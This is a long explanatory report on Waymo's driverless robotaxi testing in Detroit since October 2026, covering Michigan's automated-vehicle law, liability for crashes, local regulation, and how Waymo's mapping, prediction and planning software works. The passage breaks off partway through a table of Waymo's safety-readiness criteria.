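# Waymo's driverless cars in downtown Detroit

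## What began in Detroit in October 2026

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are driverless cars that people hail through an app. It began in 2009 as a self-driving project inside Google, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, still controls it. Waymo started running robotaxis in Detroit in the first week of October 2026. Its vehicles had been on the city's streets since November 2025, but until that week a trained person sat in the driver's seat.

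In October, Waymo's cars began running with no one in the driver's seat. Only Waymo employees can ride in them so far, and the company considers the rides testing. The city had already launched an automated shuttle pilot called Connect in 2024, but it still uses a safety operator behind the wheel, according to The National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers*.

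### The known and the unknown

Waymo's driverless phase in downtown Detroit most likely began on Monday, October 5, or Tuesday, October 6, 2026. In *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, Kast and Grainer (2026) reported for the television station WXYZ late on Tuesday that it was under way, and other coverage put the start in the same week. Waymo's blog post that day was about a silver version of its newest van (Waymo, 2026), and none of its posts over the next three weeks was about Detroit. Chris Bonelli, a product communications manager at Waymo, said that rides would at first be for employees only and that there was no timeline for a public launch.

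Waymo tests downtown and in nearby areas, and it plans to expand from there. The areas it has named are Corktown, just west of downtown; Midtown, to the north; Indian Village, a few miles east; and Hamtramck, a separate small city that Detroit almost entirely surrounds. It is unclear from this list whether driverless cars already operate in all of these places or whether Waymo still tests in some of them only with a person at the wheel.

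Along with the opening date, Waymo has withheld a map of the service area and the number of cars. Bonelli said a map would come before the public can ride. The missing number makes the test harder to judge from outside than the missing map does, because a month without incidents means much less with five cars than with a hundred. WXYZ's *Waymo launches driverless car testing in Detroit, prepares for future robotaxi service*, from November 2025, reported that the fleet would start small and grow to hundreds, but it doesn't give the current size.

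WXYZ's reporter saw no driverless car on the day of the October story. That is weak evidence that none were operating. If the fleet is small, a reporter could easily spend a day downtown without seeing one, and an empty driver's seat can be hard to recognize from the street.

A case from Philadelphia shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a Waymo has a driver. PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026) reports that a woman driving her children to school in September couldn't see anyone at the wheel of the Waymo ahead of her and took a photograph. Pennsylvania, unlike Michigan, does not permit Waymo to drive without a person at the wheel, and the state's transportation department ordered an internal investigation in response. Waymo reviewed about two dozen instances of its cars driving near the intersection within a day of the photograph and said that every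 one had a driver. Its spokesman attributed the impression to the seating position, the window tint, the light, and the fact that people now expect these cars to be empty. Waymo did the review itself, so outsiders have to take its word for the result. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the same factors could mislead anyone counting empty cars on Woodward Avenue.

### What does the driving

The "Waymo Driver" is the sensors, computer and software that Waymo fits to cars from other manufacturers. In an interview that ArcaMax carried, a Waymo manager described how the company's Michigan team connects this equipment to a car's steering, brakes and internal communications. The team works in Novi, a suburb northwest of Detroit, and had been there for many years when Waymo (2025) announced its plans for the city.

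The system has three main kinds of sensor. Cameras capture color and shape, which the software needs to read traffic lights and signs. Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, sends out laser pulses and times their return, and the computer combines many of these measurements into a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Radar is similar but uses radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. Waymo says the sensors have a range of up to three football fields, according to CityNews' *Waymo sets sights on Toronto as self-driving ride service eyes 2028 launch* (2026).

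The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo makes beforehand and which includes lane markings, stop signs and crosswalks. The software combines the map with the live sensor data, predicts what nearby drivers, cyclists and pedestrians will do, and plans a path. Westword's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (2026) gives an idea of the result. On a twenty-minute trip in August the car slowed well below the speed limit when it passed people standing at the roadside, and it crossed a dashed lane line to leave room for a man getting into a parked car. (Waymo had picked the route, so this was the system on ground of the company's choosing.)

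When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can request help from remote assistance staff, who look at the scene through the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a path. The software continues to steer and brake. Passengers can also contact customer support staff, who have a separate role and can see the cabin through interior cameras.

### Four stages, often confused

Waymo introduces its cars to a city in stages, and most of those stages are called "testing." Much of the confusion about Detroit comes from this broad use of the word.

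The first stage is manual driving, in which a person steers while the car's sensors record the streets. At the outset, this was all that happened in Detroit. CBS News' *Waymo introducing its autonomous ride service to Detroit in coming weeks* reported that in November 2025 the company told residents they would see it "manually driving around the city". WXYZ covered the same cars under a headline about driverless testing, although people were driving them.

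After that, the software drives while a person Waymo calls an autonomous specialist sits at the wheel. Specialists keep their hands off it but must be ready to grab it at any moment. Detroit had reached this stage by April 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo speeds across America, including in Detroit* (2026), and The National Law Review reported that specialists were still in the cars in September, weeks before the change. The car is already self-driving in a sense, and looks it from the sidewalk, but a clean record at this stage is partly due to the specialist, who is there to catch mistakes.

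Driverless testing removes that human. Waymo calls this "fully autonomous", and in a July post about four other cities, Waymo (2026) explained that this means no specialist is behind the wheel and only employees ride at first. The car can carry passengers as long as nobody sits where they could take the wheel. In Denver, Westword reports, Waymo moved its staff from the driver's seat to the passenger seat before taking them out altogether. Waymo has been testing this way in Detroit since October.

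Public service starts when people outside the company can get rides. Waymo first invites people from a waiting list, then opens the app to everyone. In Houston, the first step came in February 2026 and the second on August 20, so for about six months many residents could not use the city's public robotaxi service. A headline saying that Waymo has "launched" in Detroit could refer to any of these stages, which differ in whether anyone is in the driver's seat and who is allowed to ride.

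### How large Waymo is

Detroit is a small addition to Waymo's large operation. By mid-October 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week with about 4,000 cars, according to CityNews. That would be roughly 18 rides per car per day if every car were in service, though some surely were not. The fleet had grown by about a third since April, when Muller (2026), in *Axios Detroit*, put it at about 3,000.

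Ridership has grown too, though not as fast as Waymo said it would. The company reported 400,000 rides a week in early February. Later that month its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it was on track for more than a million a week by the end of the year, as KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026) reported. In October it was providing about half that many. The lifetime total of "more than 20 million" trips, which is still cited, is out of date. Waymo had passed it by February, and eight months at 400,000 rides a week would add about 14 million more.

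Growth on this scale is expensive. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division includes other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's. Outside investors have covered part of the cost. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

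The number of cities needs a correction. Kast and Grainer gave Detroit as Waymo's "11th city", and that count was out of date when they published it. A month earlier Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, had already reported 14, and by the end of October Hong had 15. Waymo's announcements and the press reports allow a reconstruction:

| Public rides began | Cities | Total |
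|---|---|---|
| By early February 2026 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami | 6 |
| February 24 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| April | Nashville | 11 |
| September 2 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| By October 21 | Las Vegas | 15 |

Detroit does not belong in the table yet, because the table counts cities where the public can ride. If it opened next, it would be the sixteenth, but Waymo lists 15 American cities as "up next", and some of the others could open first. Calling Detroit the "11th city" would have made sense in March, when Waymo served ten, but Nashville became the eleventh.

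### Reactions, and the weeks since

The city government responded with a statement from Ryan Michael, which Kast and Grainer reported along with reactions from residents and the Urban League, a civil rights organization. Opinion was mixed, as it had been when WXYZ covered the mapping cars eleven months earlier, and a few street interviews cannot show which view is more common. The October story also repeated the claim, based on driving in other cities, that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers.

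Waymo quoted Andrea Schotthoefer, president of the Epilepsy Foundation of Michigan, who welcomed the company because transportation is a serious barrier for many people with epilepsy. Waymo chose whom to quote, but the need is real. People can lose their driver's licenses because of epilepsy, and a car that requires no driver would help them.

In April, Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's center for testing automated vehicles, told Axios that Waymo's testing had little effect on city operations but that this would change as the service expanded. Axios' *Waymo's Detroit rollout raises oversight questions* (2026) quotes him asking who would move a car that had stopped and would not start again, and with what equipment. At the time, every car had a specialist aboard who could drive it away. The driverless cars have no specialist, so his question has applied to Detroit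 since October, even though only employees ride in them.

There has been little local news since then. On November 5, *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026), from the Detroit radio station WJR, reported that Tesla had begun testing its own robotaxi, the Cybercab, in the area. It described both companies as "testing" but did not say whether anyone sat in the cars. Five days later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still treated Waymo's Detroit work as a trial, with the snow yet to come. In early December, The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reported that Waymo was in 15 American cities, the same number as in October, so there is no sign that Detroit had opened in the meantime.

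In mid-November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's highways after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every American market (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*) but continued service on city streets (Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). The pause probably changes little for Detroit in the short run, since the test Waymo has described there covers downtown and nearby neighborhoods. It would matter more once people wanted to ride to the suburbs or the airport, which usually means taking a freeway.

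## What Michigan law requires of a driverless car

Michigan allows driverless cars on all of its public streets, and its automated-vehicle law does not require companies to apply for a permit first. Most of that law dates from December 9, 2016, when Governor Rick Snyder signed four bills. Until then, the state allowed only testing with a human driver, according to National Law Review's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group, noted that the driver had to be inside the car. Henry Liu of Mcity told Axios (2026) that the present rules are "very permissive".

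A company still has conditions to meet, and they depend on whether it is testing cars or offering rides through an app.

### Testing with an empty driver's seat

Section 665 of the *Michigan Vehicle Code*, which covers research and testing, best fits Waymo's current work in Detroit. Before a test begins, the company must give the secretary of state, whose department registers vehicles, proof that the car is insured under Michigan's no-fault law. Only an employee, a contractor or someone else the company has authorized may operate the car. An authorized person who may lawfully drive in the United States must also be able to monitor it and, if necessary, "promptly take control of the vehicle's movements". If that person does not or cannot take over, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

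Section 665 expressly covers testing without a human operator, and it does not require the monitor to sit in the car. An empty Waymo needs a remote monitor, but Waymo's remote assistance staff fit that role awkwardly because they advise the software and do not steer or brake. It is unclear from section 665 and the code's list of automated-vehicle definitions whether suggesting a path counts as taking control of the car's movements. The car's ability to stop by itself may be enough in practice, although the section seems to require both that ability and a person who can intervene.

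Section 665 does not require the state to examine how well the software drives or to approve a company's decision to remove the specialist from the car. Waymo made that decision through an internal process. A company that breaks the testing rules commits a civil infraction, the same class of offense as an ordinary traffic violation, and may have to pay a fine. The secretary of state may also suspend or cancel a company's special manufacturer plates after a hearing if the company misuses them. It is unclear whether Waymo's Detroit cars carry these plates.

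Section 665 also has two provisions that apply beyond testing. One gives automated vehicles general permission to use streets and highways. The other makes an engaged automated driving system the "driver or operator" under traffic law, and treats it as electronically performing any physical act the law requires of a driver. Traffic rules assume that a car has a driver, so without this provision the absence of a human driver could arguably violate some of them.

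### Carrying passengers

Section 606b allows on-demand automated motor vehicle networks, the Michigan Legislature's term for robotaxi apps, on any highway, road or street in the state. But under the definitions in section 2b, the cars in a network must belong to a "participating fleet". This means that a "motor vehicle manufacturer" supplies or controls them, or that they operate in a SAVE project, an optional scheme that only motor vehicle manufacturers can join.

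Waymo does not build cars from scratch, so it matters who counts as a manufacturer. A conventional carmaker qualifies if it has made and distributed vehicles in the United States that meet federal safety standards. Another company can qualify by meeting three conditions:

- It has manufactured automated vehicles in the United States that meet those standards.
- It has driven automated vehicles at least 1,000,000 miles on American public roads with the system engaged and a test driver.
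- It has at least $10 million of insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance, and has given the state evidence of it.

Waymo should easily meet the mileage requirement. The definition counts miles with a test driver, not the driverless miles, which the National Law Review put above 200 million, but Waymo has plenty of both. By July 2026 it had driven more than 300,000 miles in Washington, D.C., alone, where the law requires a person at the wheel, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026).

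The word "manufactured" is harder to apply to Waymo. Its newest van, the Ojai, comes from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and Waymo adds its hardware and software in Mesa, Arizona, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). If fitting a driving system turns an ordinary van into an automated vehicle, Waymo manufactures automated vehicles in Mesa. But the code has a separate term, "upfitter", for a company that modifies a finished vehicle in this way. Upfitters may test cars under section 665, yet the definition of a passenger network does not mention them.

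The law firm Miller Canfield raised this problem soon after Snyder signed the bills. Its *Michigan’s New Automated Vehicle Legislation* suggests that "manufacturer" could include a company that buys a fleet, retrofits it and certifies that the result meets federal standards. A joint venture with a recognized carmaker might also work. The firm also noted that the acts do not expressly prohibit a robotaxi service that falls outside the definition. Such a service could arguably operate anyway, but without the definition's main benefit, protection from local fees and rules.

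### The SAVE option

To start a SAVE (Safe Autonomous Vehicle) project under section 665b, a manufacturer must certify that it owns or controls the cars, that they can obey traffic law, and that each has an automated driving system, automatic crash notification and a data recorder. It can begin at any time after notifying the Michigan Department of State. The manufacturer chooses the project's boundaries, which might be part of a city or a university campus, and must keep its public service inside them.

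In return for this freedom, the manufacturer takes on duties that the other provisions do not impose. It must keep incident records and send periodic safety summaries to the state and to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It must also publish a privacy statement and, subject to the no-fault law, assume liability for each incident in which the driving system is at fault.

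Given these duties, it is unclear why a company would volunteer. Miller Canfield pointed out that a manufacturer could avoid the extra reporting by running the same service as an ordinary network. The only reason it could offer for volunteering was that the state might later announce some other benefit.

| | Testing | Network outside SAVE | SAVE project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Makers of driving systems and upfitters | Apps whose cars a motor vehicle manufacturer supplies or controls | Motor vehicle manufacturers |
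| What the company gives the state first | Proof of insurance | Evidence of $10 million of cover, if it is not a conventional carmaker | The same, plus notice of self-certification and boundaries |
| Regular incident summaries | No | No | Yes |
| Liability when the system is at fault | Ordinary law | Ordinary law | Manufacturer assumes it |
| Express ban on local fees and rules | No | Yes, through 2027 | Yes, through 2027 |

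Which route Waymo has used in Michigan is unknown. The testing provisions may be enough while only its employees ride, but that becomes much less plausible once it opens the app to the public. An outsider could try asking the Michigan Department of State, which receives the notice that begins a SAVE project and handles applications for manufacturer plates. In *Michigan autonomous manufacturer plate recipinents*, Carroll (2018) requested the plate applications of companies working on automated vehicles, and the department released them, with personal details removed, for $68.12. The published correspondence does not name Waymo, but a similar request today might produce records that do.

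### An injury crash downtown

Suppose a driverless Waymo turns across a crosswalk on Woodward Avenue and breaks a pedestrian's leg, and the software was at fault. Under traffic law, the automated driving system is the driver, and an employee in the back seat is just a passenger. If a remote worker's bad answer contributed to the crash, that worker's legal role could depend on which provisions Waymo was using. In a SAVE project, "any remote or expert-controlled assist activity" can count as the driver along with the software, but section 665 has no such phrase.

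Police would then have to decide whom to cite, and the law firm Miller Canfield found a gap in the code on this point. The code defines a driver as a person, which can be a human being or a company but not a computer program. Yet the legislature made the program the driver, which left it "literally liable", in the firm's words. This makes little sense because a program cannot pay a fine. A court might decide that the company operates the car. The firm thought the operator of an on-demand network might be an exception, so Waymo could be easier to cite after it opens to the public than it is now.

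WEMU's *Driverless Vehicles Are On Their Way In Michigan* (2018) reported that the state's advisory Council on Future Mobility was still asking who, or what, would get the ticket for a driverless car's traffic violation. The legislature later answered this in part for "automated vehicle roadways", which the state transportation department can designate. For certain violations on those roadways, the state can mail the citation to the car's registered owner, whom the code presumes responsible unless the owner shows otherwise. The automated-vehicle provisions contain no matching rule for ordinary streets such as Woodward.

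Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to send a robotaxi company a notice of noncompliance, which triggers a review by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. If the company can't fix the problem, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, whereas Michigan has no comparable permit.

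It is easier to determine who pays the pedestrian's medical bills, because no one has to work out what the software did wrong. Under Michigan's no-fault system, people injured by a car usually claim first from their own auto insurer or that of a relative in the same household, whoever caused the crash. That insurer pays medical costs up to the policy's limit and part of any lost wages. A pedestrian with no such policy can claim from a backup plan.

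Fault matters if the pedestrian also wants compensation for pain and suffering. Michigan allows such a claim only when the crash causes death, permanent serious disfigurement or serious impairment of a body function, and a badly broken leg might qualify. The possible defendants include the carmaker, the software developer and the fleet operator, according to *Michigan Self-Driving Car Accident* (2026) by Michigan Auto Law, an injury firm with a financial interest in such cases. In a SAVE project, the statute at least identifies who has assumed liability. Otherwise the pedestrian has to rely on general law, probably by arguing that the product was defective. According to National Law Review's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a plaintiff might try to prove, for example, that the software was poorly designed for predicting pedestrians' movements, that a sensor was faulty, or that the company failed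 to disclose the system's limits.

Such a claim would probably be harder than one against a human who ran a red light. The company holds most of the evidence, and only the SAVE provisions require a crash data recorder. The Michigan lawyer Stephen Sinas, writing when driverless cars were still a few years away, said there were "no clear answers" on fault because the state had not adapted its liability laws. The 2016 acts give manufacturers one clear protection in section 665a, under which they are not liable for modifications that somebody else made without their consent. That should not help Jaguar or Zeekr much, since they probably agreed to Waymo's modifications.

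Arbitration could be another obstacle for a passenger. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that arbitration over crashes often favors the developers and can be secret, as Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws* reported. Arbitration normally depends on an agreement, so it should concern a pedestrian who never signed up for the app less.

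The pedestrian or a bystander would call the police, and Waymo would have to report the crash to NHTSA under a standing 2021 federal order that covers manufacturers' crashes involving automated driving systems. The state would receive incident summaries only if Waymo were running a SAVE project. Michigan's automated-vehicle provisions do not require Waymo to report to Detroit's city government, which would have to rely on its police or on whatever the company agreed to share.

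### Who is in charge

Traditionally in American law, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver, a policy expert told the Star Tribune (*Driverless taxis in Minneapolis*). That division is less clear when the driver is part of the vehicle. NHTSA can investigate software defects and oversee recalls, while Michigan decides whether the car may use the road. Detroit's police enforce traffic laws, and the city has to keep its streets moving. Axios found in the spring that no single body was fully in charge, and in October the city said that the state regulates Waymo's deployment, according to Kast and Grainer.

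In May, Crain's Detroit Business reported that the rules for crashes were unsettled. According to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxis Roll Into Detroit While Crash Rules Stall Out* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that article, city planners had asked Waymo who would tow or restart a stalled car, but no ordinance or formal policy answered the question yet. It also reported that towing instructions and a hotline for first responders were still in draft. Waymo and the city may have settled some of this before the specialists left the cars in October, but residents would have little way to check a private agreement.

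### What changes after 2027

Section 606b bars Detroit and other local governments from imposing a fee, registration, franchise or regulation on a robotaxi network. This ban applies through December 31, 2027.

The legislature could move that date again. The bar was originally due to end on December 31, 2022, as Miller Canfield noted at the time, but an amendment that took effect on December 13, 2022 extended it to 2027. As of August 2025, section 606b still had the 2027 date and had not been amended since 2022. It is unclear whether legislators have introduced a bill on it in 2026.

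If the bar lapses, Detroit could try to charge a fee per ride, require a license or demand data about stalled cars. It probably could not ban driverless cars, because section 665 would still permit them on the state's streets. A rule requiring a person in every driver's seat might also conflict with state law. The bar has never clearly covered a company that is only testing, so the city may have slightly more power to regulate today than people assume. It has shown no sign of wanting to use that power.

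Congress could narrow that room again with the SELF DRIVE Act, which would override many state and local restrictions, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released the draft with Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. The bill would replace the 2021 reporting order with a national database that cities could consult, but it would bar cities from requiring separate reports of the same crashes from companies. Existing law would still govern lawsuits over crashes. The bill was still in a House committee in May.

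### What other cities have tried

Minneapolis is an example of what a city might do without Michigan's bar. On October 1, 2026, its council voted 7 to 6 for an ordinance that would have required every robotaxi to carry a licensed driver with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Companies would have had to pay this "human safety monitor" at least the minimum wage. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that no other American city had proposed a similar measure, and Waymo called the ordinance a "de facto ban".

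Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance* quotes his argument that a monitor would cancel out the benefit for riders who prefer no driver, including some disabled people whom human drivers have turned away. The council voted 7 to 5 on October 15 to override him but needed nine votes, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters plan to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026).

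Overriding the veto might not have settled the matter. Minnesota's legislature had failed to agree on statewide rules in the spring, and it was unclear whether cities had the authority to make their own, according to MPR News' *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote* (2026). Frey wrote in his veto letter that cities should have a role in matters such as curbs, emergencies, traffic enforcement and insurance, and that the ordinance had ignored these, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026).

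Unlike Michigan, Washington, D.C., allows testing only with a person at the wheel, so Waymo needed new legislation before it could test without one. Councilmember Charles Allen proposed a bill that would have let companies progress from driverless testing to a limited passenger service by 2028. It capped robotaxis at 200 per company and 800 in total, and included rules on disability access and protections for people injured in crashes. *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that an earlier version also set a $6 million fee for a three-year permit and a tax of 15 cents a mile.

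The bill died in committee on November 12, 2026, on a 3–3 vote, so the cars still need a person at the wheel. Its opponents were mainly worried about jobs, but they also raised problems specific to the capital, such as motorcades and protests. FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* reported that Janeese Lewis George, the mayor-elect, said the city could not be a "guinea pig". The opponents said they were open to driverless cars eventually.

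### Light rules or local control

Michigan's original case for light rules was largely about industry. Michigan Public (2016) reported that at a hearing that year, a General Motors engineer praised the bills as a way to bring development into the state quickly, and an official described a "wrestling match" with other states over the future of the business. Kirk Steudle, then the state's transportation director, told Fortune (2016) that California's requirements were too restrictive. He thought the data California published meant little to anyone but engineers and mostly helped companies learn about each other.

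Another argument for uniform rules is that a short ride could otherwise fall under two sets of local regulations, because Waymo's Detroit test area includes the separate city of Hamtramck. If driverless cars crash less than people do, each year of delay also leads to avoidable injuries, which is Ibrahim's argument against Washington's decision. How far that argument applies to Detroit depends on whether the crash record from other cities holds there.

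Steudle's point about data is less convincing now. The National Law Review noted in September that Waymo is the only company that shares its mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Without the others' mileage, a state that wants to welcome the safer companies cannot easily tell which ones they are.

The case for local control is strongest for problems on a particular street on a particular day. Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* reports that after someone moved a road-closure sign, a Waymo treated it as the edge of the road and drove into a farmers market, and that others drove into active paving work. Colorado law prevents Denver from regulating automated vehicles, and the city could not require Waymo to share data. Waymo did have a state permit, but officials said it had only needed to check a box certifying that its technology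 was safe. A permit requirement alone might not give Michigan much more protection than it has now.

Cities can use their power badly, or use it to keep driverless cars out while claiming to welcome them. Michigan's bar on local regulation stops a city from requiring a human in every driver's seat, but it also blocks very different demands, such as a phone number for the fire department or a monthly list of stalled cars. Until the bar expires, Detroit can ask Waymo's network for the number and the list but cannot require them.

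## From mapping the streets to removing the specialist

Michigan lets the company decide when its cars no longer need a person at the wheel. Waymo made that decision for Detroit about eleven months after announcing its plans. Its own rules required an internal safety review first.

### Eleven months in Detroit

Waymo drove around Detroit long before it planned to carry passengers there. Its Novi office opened in 2016, WXYZ reported, and engineers used the area to test new vehicles and collect data in snow. The company also had a factory in the city until 2025. According to 105.1 The Bounce's *Waymo launches robotaxis in Detroit after GM closed rival service* (2025), the factory employed sixty people at its peak, and most moved to an office in Novi or to other divisions of the parts supplier Magna.

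The new Waymo vans that residents spotted late in the summer of 2025 were doing this older test work, Jake Tretter, a Waymo program manager in Novi, told Schwab (2025) in *Q&A*. Waymo began preparing for a robotaxi service with the announcement of November 3, 2025, and employees started driving the streets manually that week. By April 9, 2026, when Axios reported on the tests, the software was driving with a specialist at the wheel. That stage may have begun weeks or months earlier. It lasted until the first week of October, so Detroit had at least about six months of supervised self-driving.

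Denver took about as long. In July, ten months after Waymo arrived there, Metzger (2026) reported in *No-mo drivers* that driverless rides were weeks away. Tretter had told Schwab to expect a slower pace in northern cities than in Miami or Dallas, because Waymo had to validate its driving in snow and ice.

Each stage gives Waymo information that the previous one could not. Manual driving produces the map, along with recordings of local traffic that engineers can use for training. Supervised self-driving shows how the software handles the same streets and when the specialist has to take over. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues that driving with no one behind the wheel exposes situations that human supervisors and simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". That is a good reason to start with a few cars and employees. It also means that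 six months with specialists could not have removed all the uncertainty about the first driverless miles.

It is less clear what would make Waymo return to an earlier stage in Detroit. Waymo would presumably drive a street again if its map were faulty, and change the software and repeat the tests if the cars drove poorly under supervision. There is no public threshold for pulling back driverless cars. Favarò, Schnelle and other Waymo staff write in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) that single events have blocked planned deployments and restricted active ones, but they do not describe those events.

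### Making the map and keeping it current

To map a new area, Waymo employees drive sensor-equipped cars down each street while the lidar records the street's shape in three dimensions (Waymo, 2020). Waymo turns the recordings into a map with lane lines, traffic signals and speed limits, and tests it before sharing it with the fleet.

The car uses this map to work out where it is. GPS can fail between downtown's tall buildings, so the software also matches live sensor data against the map. The map also supplies facts that the sensors may not pick up in time. If another car is approaching from a side street, for example, the map shows whether that car has a stop sign. The software can then check whether the other car is going too fast to stop and, if so, react early.

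Streets change after Waymo has mapped them. When the sensor data and the map differ, the car can reroute itself and send the change to the operations center and the other cars, though the mapping team sometimes checks it first. Waymo now calls the map a "prior", a starting assumption that new evidence can override. Noticing that the map is wrong is the difficult part. The National Law Review reported that Waymo recalled its vehicles in June 2026 after at least 13 had driven into closed freeway construction zones.

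### From sensor data to a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two models that process sensor data at different speeds. The fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into tracked objects, such as a cyclist with a position and a speed. The slow one is a vision-language model, which relates images to concepts expressed in words. Waymo trained it with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to help with unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead but the lanes are physically clear, this model can signal that the car should turn around or go another way. It is too slow to steer and is weak at spatial reasoning, so it only supplies hints.

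A further component, the World Decoder, takes the output of both models, predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, explain this step in more detail for a research model built at Waymo. Its inputs are:

- the recent position, direction, speed and size of each nearby road user
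- the road layout, as short line segments labeled by type
- the recent state of the traffic lights, with a measure of confidence

The model predicts the next eleven seconds from five seconds of this history. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 400 feet in eleven seconds.

The model predicts the future in small steps, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. At each step it selects a movement from a fixed set for each road user it is modeling, of which there are eight in this research. The choice depends on the scene and on what all eight did in the earlier steps. The probability of a whole future is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated given the ones before. Within a step the model treats the road users as independent, so a driver's reaction to a swerving cyclist can appear only from the next step on. The Waymo car can be one of the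 eight, which lets the model predict how others will respond to it.

Baniodeh and colleagues trained the model on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Its predictions and its driving in simulation improved steadily as they used more computing power. For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more data to capture rare situations. A small model suits a computer that has to fit in a car, but the need for rare examples makes it harder to know when there is enough training data.

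Choosing a route is separate from planning the car's movements along it. Waymo explains route choice only in outline. The software selects streets that lead to the destination and can reroute if it detects a closure. The planner then works out the lane, speed and exact path, based on what the people nearby are likely to do.

A separate validation layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it, and can block it. This is Waymo's main departure from "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies moving toward such systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that a purely end-to-end system could not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo has a commercial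 interest in saying so, because a high bar favors the company with the most driving data. But a second check on every path is useful even if its rivals are right about the rest.

### Adapting the software to Detroit

Waymo uses its existing driving software in each new city instead of training a new driver. According to *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), it compares the software's performance there with a proven baseline and looks for local differences. Where it finds a problem, it refines the software, tests the change on the road and in simulation, and includes it in a regular release. The company says each new city requires fewer changes.

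Some of the differences are legal. In San Francisco, cars may not exceed 10 miles an hour when passing a bus stopped at certain boarding areas, so Waymo put those areas in its map. Others are visual, such as Austin's horizontal traffic lights or the hundreds of mannequins outside shops in Los Angeles' Fashion District, which software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross. Detroit has the "Michigan left", in which a driver turns left by passing the intersection, making a U-turn through an opening in the median and turning right. Waymo uses its human drivers to learn this maneuver, The National Law Review reported. The map can show where the turn is permitted, but the software also has to judge gaps in the oncoming traffic and anticipate other drivers making the same turn.

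An experiment from February 2026 suggests how much a map can contribute. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a driving model on human driving in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The model reached its goal in 42% of the test scenarios. They then built a practice simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and filled it with copies of the model that learned by driving among one another. The copies gained points for reaching a goal and lost them for collisions or leaving the road. A penalty for straying too far from the original model kept their driving humanlike. The success rate rose to over 90%, without any training on human driving in Singapore.

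Neither figure is an estimate for Detroit, because Waymo's system is far larger and Detroit differs much less from Phoenix than Singapore does from Boston. But the first result shows why Waymo can't assume that a system that drives well in one city will drive well in another. The second suggests that the map accounts for much of the local difference, which would help explain how the company can enter so many cities at once. Still, a model that fails in several percent of short simulated trips is far from ready to drive without a specialist, and Waymo needs a stricter test before it removes one.

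### The twelve criteria

In 2020, Waymo published its Safety Framework, the methods and internal rules it uses to decide whether its cars are ready. Its standard is "absence of unreasonable risk", an industry definition of safety that accepts some remaining risk. In 2025, Favarò and colleagues divided the decision into twelve criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The start in Detroit should therefore have required this review.

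| Criterion | What Waymo has to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | It has found the hazards in the car, its behavior and its operation, and reduced those above a risk target | Hazard analyses and checks that the fixes work |
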